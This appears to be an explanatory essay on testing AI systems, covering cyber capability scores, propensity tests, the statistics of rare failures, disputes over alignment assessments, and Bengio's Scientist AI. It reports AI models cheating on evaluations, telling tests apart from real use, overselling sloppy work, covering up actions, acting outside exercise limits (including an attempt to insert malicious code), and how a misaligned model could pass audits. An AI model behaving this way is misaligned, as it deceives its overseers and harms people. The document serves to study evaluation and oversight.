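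Different tests can give very different impressions of one model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured the model's ability to find new flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". It also beat Zero Energy in every completed run, which someone who saw only the Elite results might not have expected.

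A model that fails the harder test can still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, but some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on it. They used login details that people had left exposed online and had help from hundreds of other agents, neither of which was available on AISI's range.

Scores can also be too high. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it lacks. Testers can usually discover the cheating by reading the record of what the model did, but that record doesn't show what the model could have done with more time or better tools.

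### Keeping a system weak

Measuring a dangerous ability doesn't remove it, but developers can try to do so by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI tested this on protein models whose weights are public. Filtering the data reduced the dangerous abilities without much harm to the useful ones, but further training could sometimes restore the dangerous ones.

Hacking is harder to filter out, because a model that is good at finding flaws to fix is also good at finding flaws to exploit. A developer could instead stop training more capable models. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause, but the company's worry about less careful rivals applies here too.

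A limit at one company would also protect the public only until other developers caught up. AISI found in mid-2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open models would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward.

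### Testing what a model tends to do

A propensity test measures how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. Testers write a scenario, such as a programming job in which the model could secretly weaken a safety tool, and make sure the model could also do the job honestly. They run the scenario many times and then have people or other models read the transcripts.

In April 2026 AISI used tests like this to find out whether Claude models would sabotage research on AI safety. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to. AISI called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that the models would never do it in real work. When asked, all the models tested could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from records of ordinary use.

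That ability matters because a model with bad intentions would have good reason to behave well whenever it thought it was in a test. Having the ability doesn't prove that the models changed their behaviour, or even that they thought about being in a test without being asked. But agents can learn a lot about their surroundings. AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

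Making scenarios more realistic and testing with real tools both help, but testing with real tools can be dangerous. AISI gave seven models internet access and switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The test revealed behaviour that a sealed simulation might have missed, but only by exposing real people to it.

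### How many clean trials are enough

Rare behaviour is a further problem. Suppose a model goes through 3,000 trials without a single bad act. If its true rate of bad acts is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the rate were one in 1,000, that probability would be about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

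Capability tests need far fewer trials when the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is enough to conclude with the same confidence that it would beat Zero Energy at least 78% of the time.

Long tests are also expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price 3,000 trials would cost about $500,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials and $500 million. Testers can reduce the cost by concentrating on situations where they expect problems, but they may not know which those are.

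Before the incidents of 2026 came to light, Mythos 5 had done better in Anthropic's tests than most earlier Claude models, but it acted harmfully in most runs of a simulation that Anthropic built afterwards. The earlier tests had not contained the conditions that brought out this behaviour, so running them many more times would not have revealed it.

### The dispute over alignment assessments

In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own would probably have revealed them, and therefore concluded that the model had no such goals. It did not think the model's reckless actions and rare cover-ups implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm.

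This case has strengths. Anthropic used more than one test, and hiding a goal from audits, training records and months of daily use is much harder than hiding it from a single questionnaire. The company also identified the right weakness, recklessness in pursuit of a difficult task, which later led Claude models to enter real systems. It seems to have underestimated how much harm that weakness could do.

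Redwood Research's critique focuses on the claim that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. Redwood does not think much depended in April on whether this claim was true, because models at Mythos Preview's capability level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever an assessment found. If that is right, people were safe mainly because the model's capabilities were limited, and the assessment has not yet been used on a model for which a wrong answer would be disastrous.

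The blogger Zvi makes a similar point in *Claude Mythos*, despite being confident that Anthropic had judged this model's alignment correctly. Zvi argues that a misaligned model would pass all the evaluations using fairly simple strategies, if it happened to learn them in training without anyone noticing, and that an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model confirmed this.

Anthropic's argument also depends on its belief that the model is bad at deception. If a later model is good at deception, Anthropic can no longer argue that the model cannot scheme or that tests would have revealed scheming.

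*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from Redwood Research, raises a more ordinary objection. It describes everyday work with AI agents, mostly Anthropic's, in which the agents produced sloppy results and presented them as better than they were. It acknowledges that the tasks were unusually hard and their results difficult to check, which makes such problems more common and more visible. Overselling work is much less serious than sabotage, but it is misalignment that many users could encounter. It also suggests that a model can earn a good overall rating while often misleading the people who rely on it most.

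### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these weaknesses, tests of goals and propensities now affect which models reach the public. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

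OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's staff start using it. This could catch problems that a test before public release would miss. For example, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for the public.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company had added safeguards because of a Critical rating for hacking, but had withheld a model completely because of poor results in alignment tests. Two decisions by one company don't establish a general pattern, but they are evidence against the view that companies base their important decisions on capability thresholds and treat alignment tests as a formality.

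A failed alignment test is also better evidence than a passed one. A model has little reason to pretend to be deceptive, so a failure probably reflects a real problem. A pass could mean that the model is well behaved, that it recognised the test, or that the testers didn't try the situations in which it would misbehave.

A good test result is less reliable when a developer has tested several versions of a model. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and a developer trains five versions, all of them dangerous. If the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one version passes, in which case the developer would release a dangerous model with a good score. Finding out why each version failed and holding some tests back until the end would reduce this risk. Training directly against the test would increase it, because a model could learn to pass the test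 without becoming safer.

### Capable systems without goals

Developers can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than its goals, but they are under great pressure not to limit those capabilities. One solution would be to build very capable systems that have no goals to test.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposes a design called "Scientist AI" with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it would produce theories that explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a change to a power grid's controls would cause a blackout, it might answer 4%, but it would have no preference about whether the blackout happened.

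Scientist AI would differ from today's models mainly in its training. Developers train current models to imitate people and then to produce answers or actions that people reward. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model could pick up goals from both stages, including self-preservation. They would train Scientist AI only to explain and predict. Researchers could then use it to speed up science, and developers could use it as a guardrail for ordinary agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would do harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

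Carlsmith agrees that people could probably get much useful intellectual work from AI systems that lack the properties of a dangerous agent. But he expects companies to build agents anyway for long projects, such as helping a business grow over five years. Agency could also appear without anyone intending it, even in a model trained only to predict text.

The main objection to Scientist AI is that people would turn it into an agent. A short program could query it to find which of 100 possible actions would be most likely to increase a company's sales, carry out that action, report the result and repeat the process. Scientist AI would still have no goal, but the combined system would pursue sales for as long as it ran. Carlsmith's analysis applies equally to an agent built from separate parts.

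One advantage of such an agent over those of 2026 is that its goal would be written in the program, where people could read and change it. But they might still choose a goal like "increase sales", which leaves out almost everything else people care about, and a strong predictor might then recommend harmful ways of achieving it. People could also choose a harmful goal on purpose. The drug-design software had no goals of its own either, but it proposed thousands of toxic molecules once its users reversed the scoring.

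The guardrail version partly answers this objection, because it assumes that people will build agents and gives them a way to check what those agents do. But the guardrail would have to predict an action's effects at least as well as the agent that chose it, which becomes harder as agents discover new kinds of attack. It would also protect people only from agents whose owners had installed it, and criminals running an open model on their own computers would have no reason to install it.
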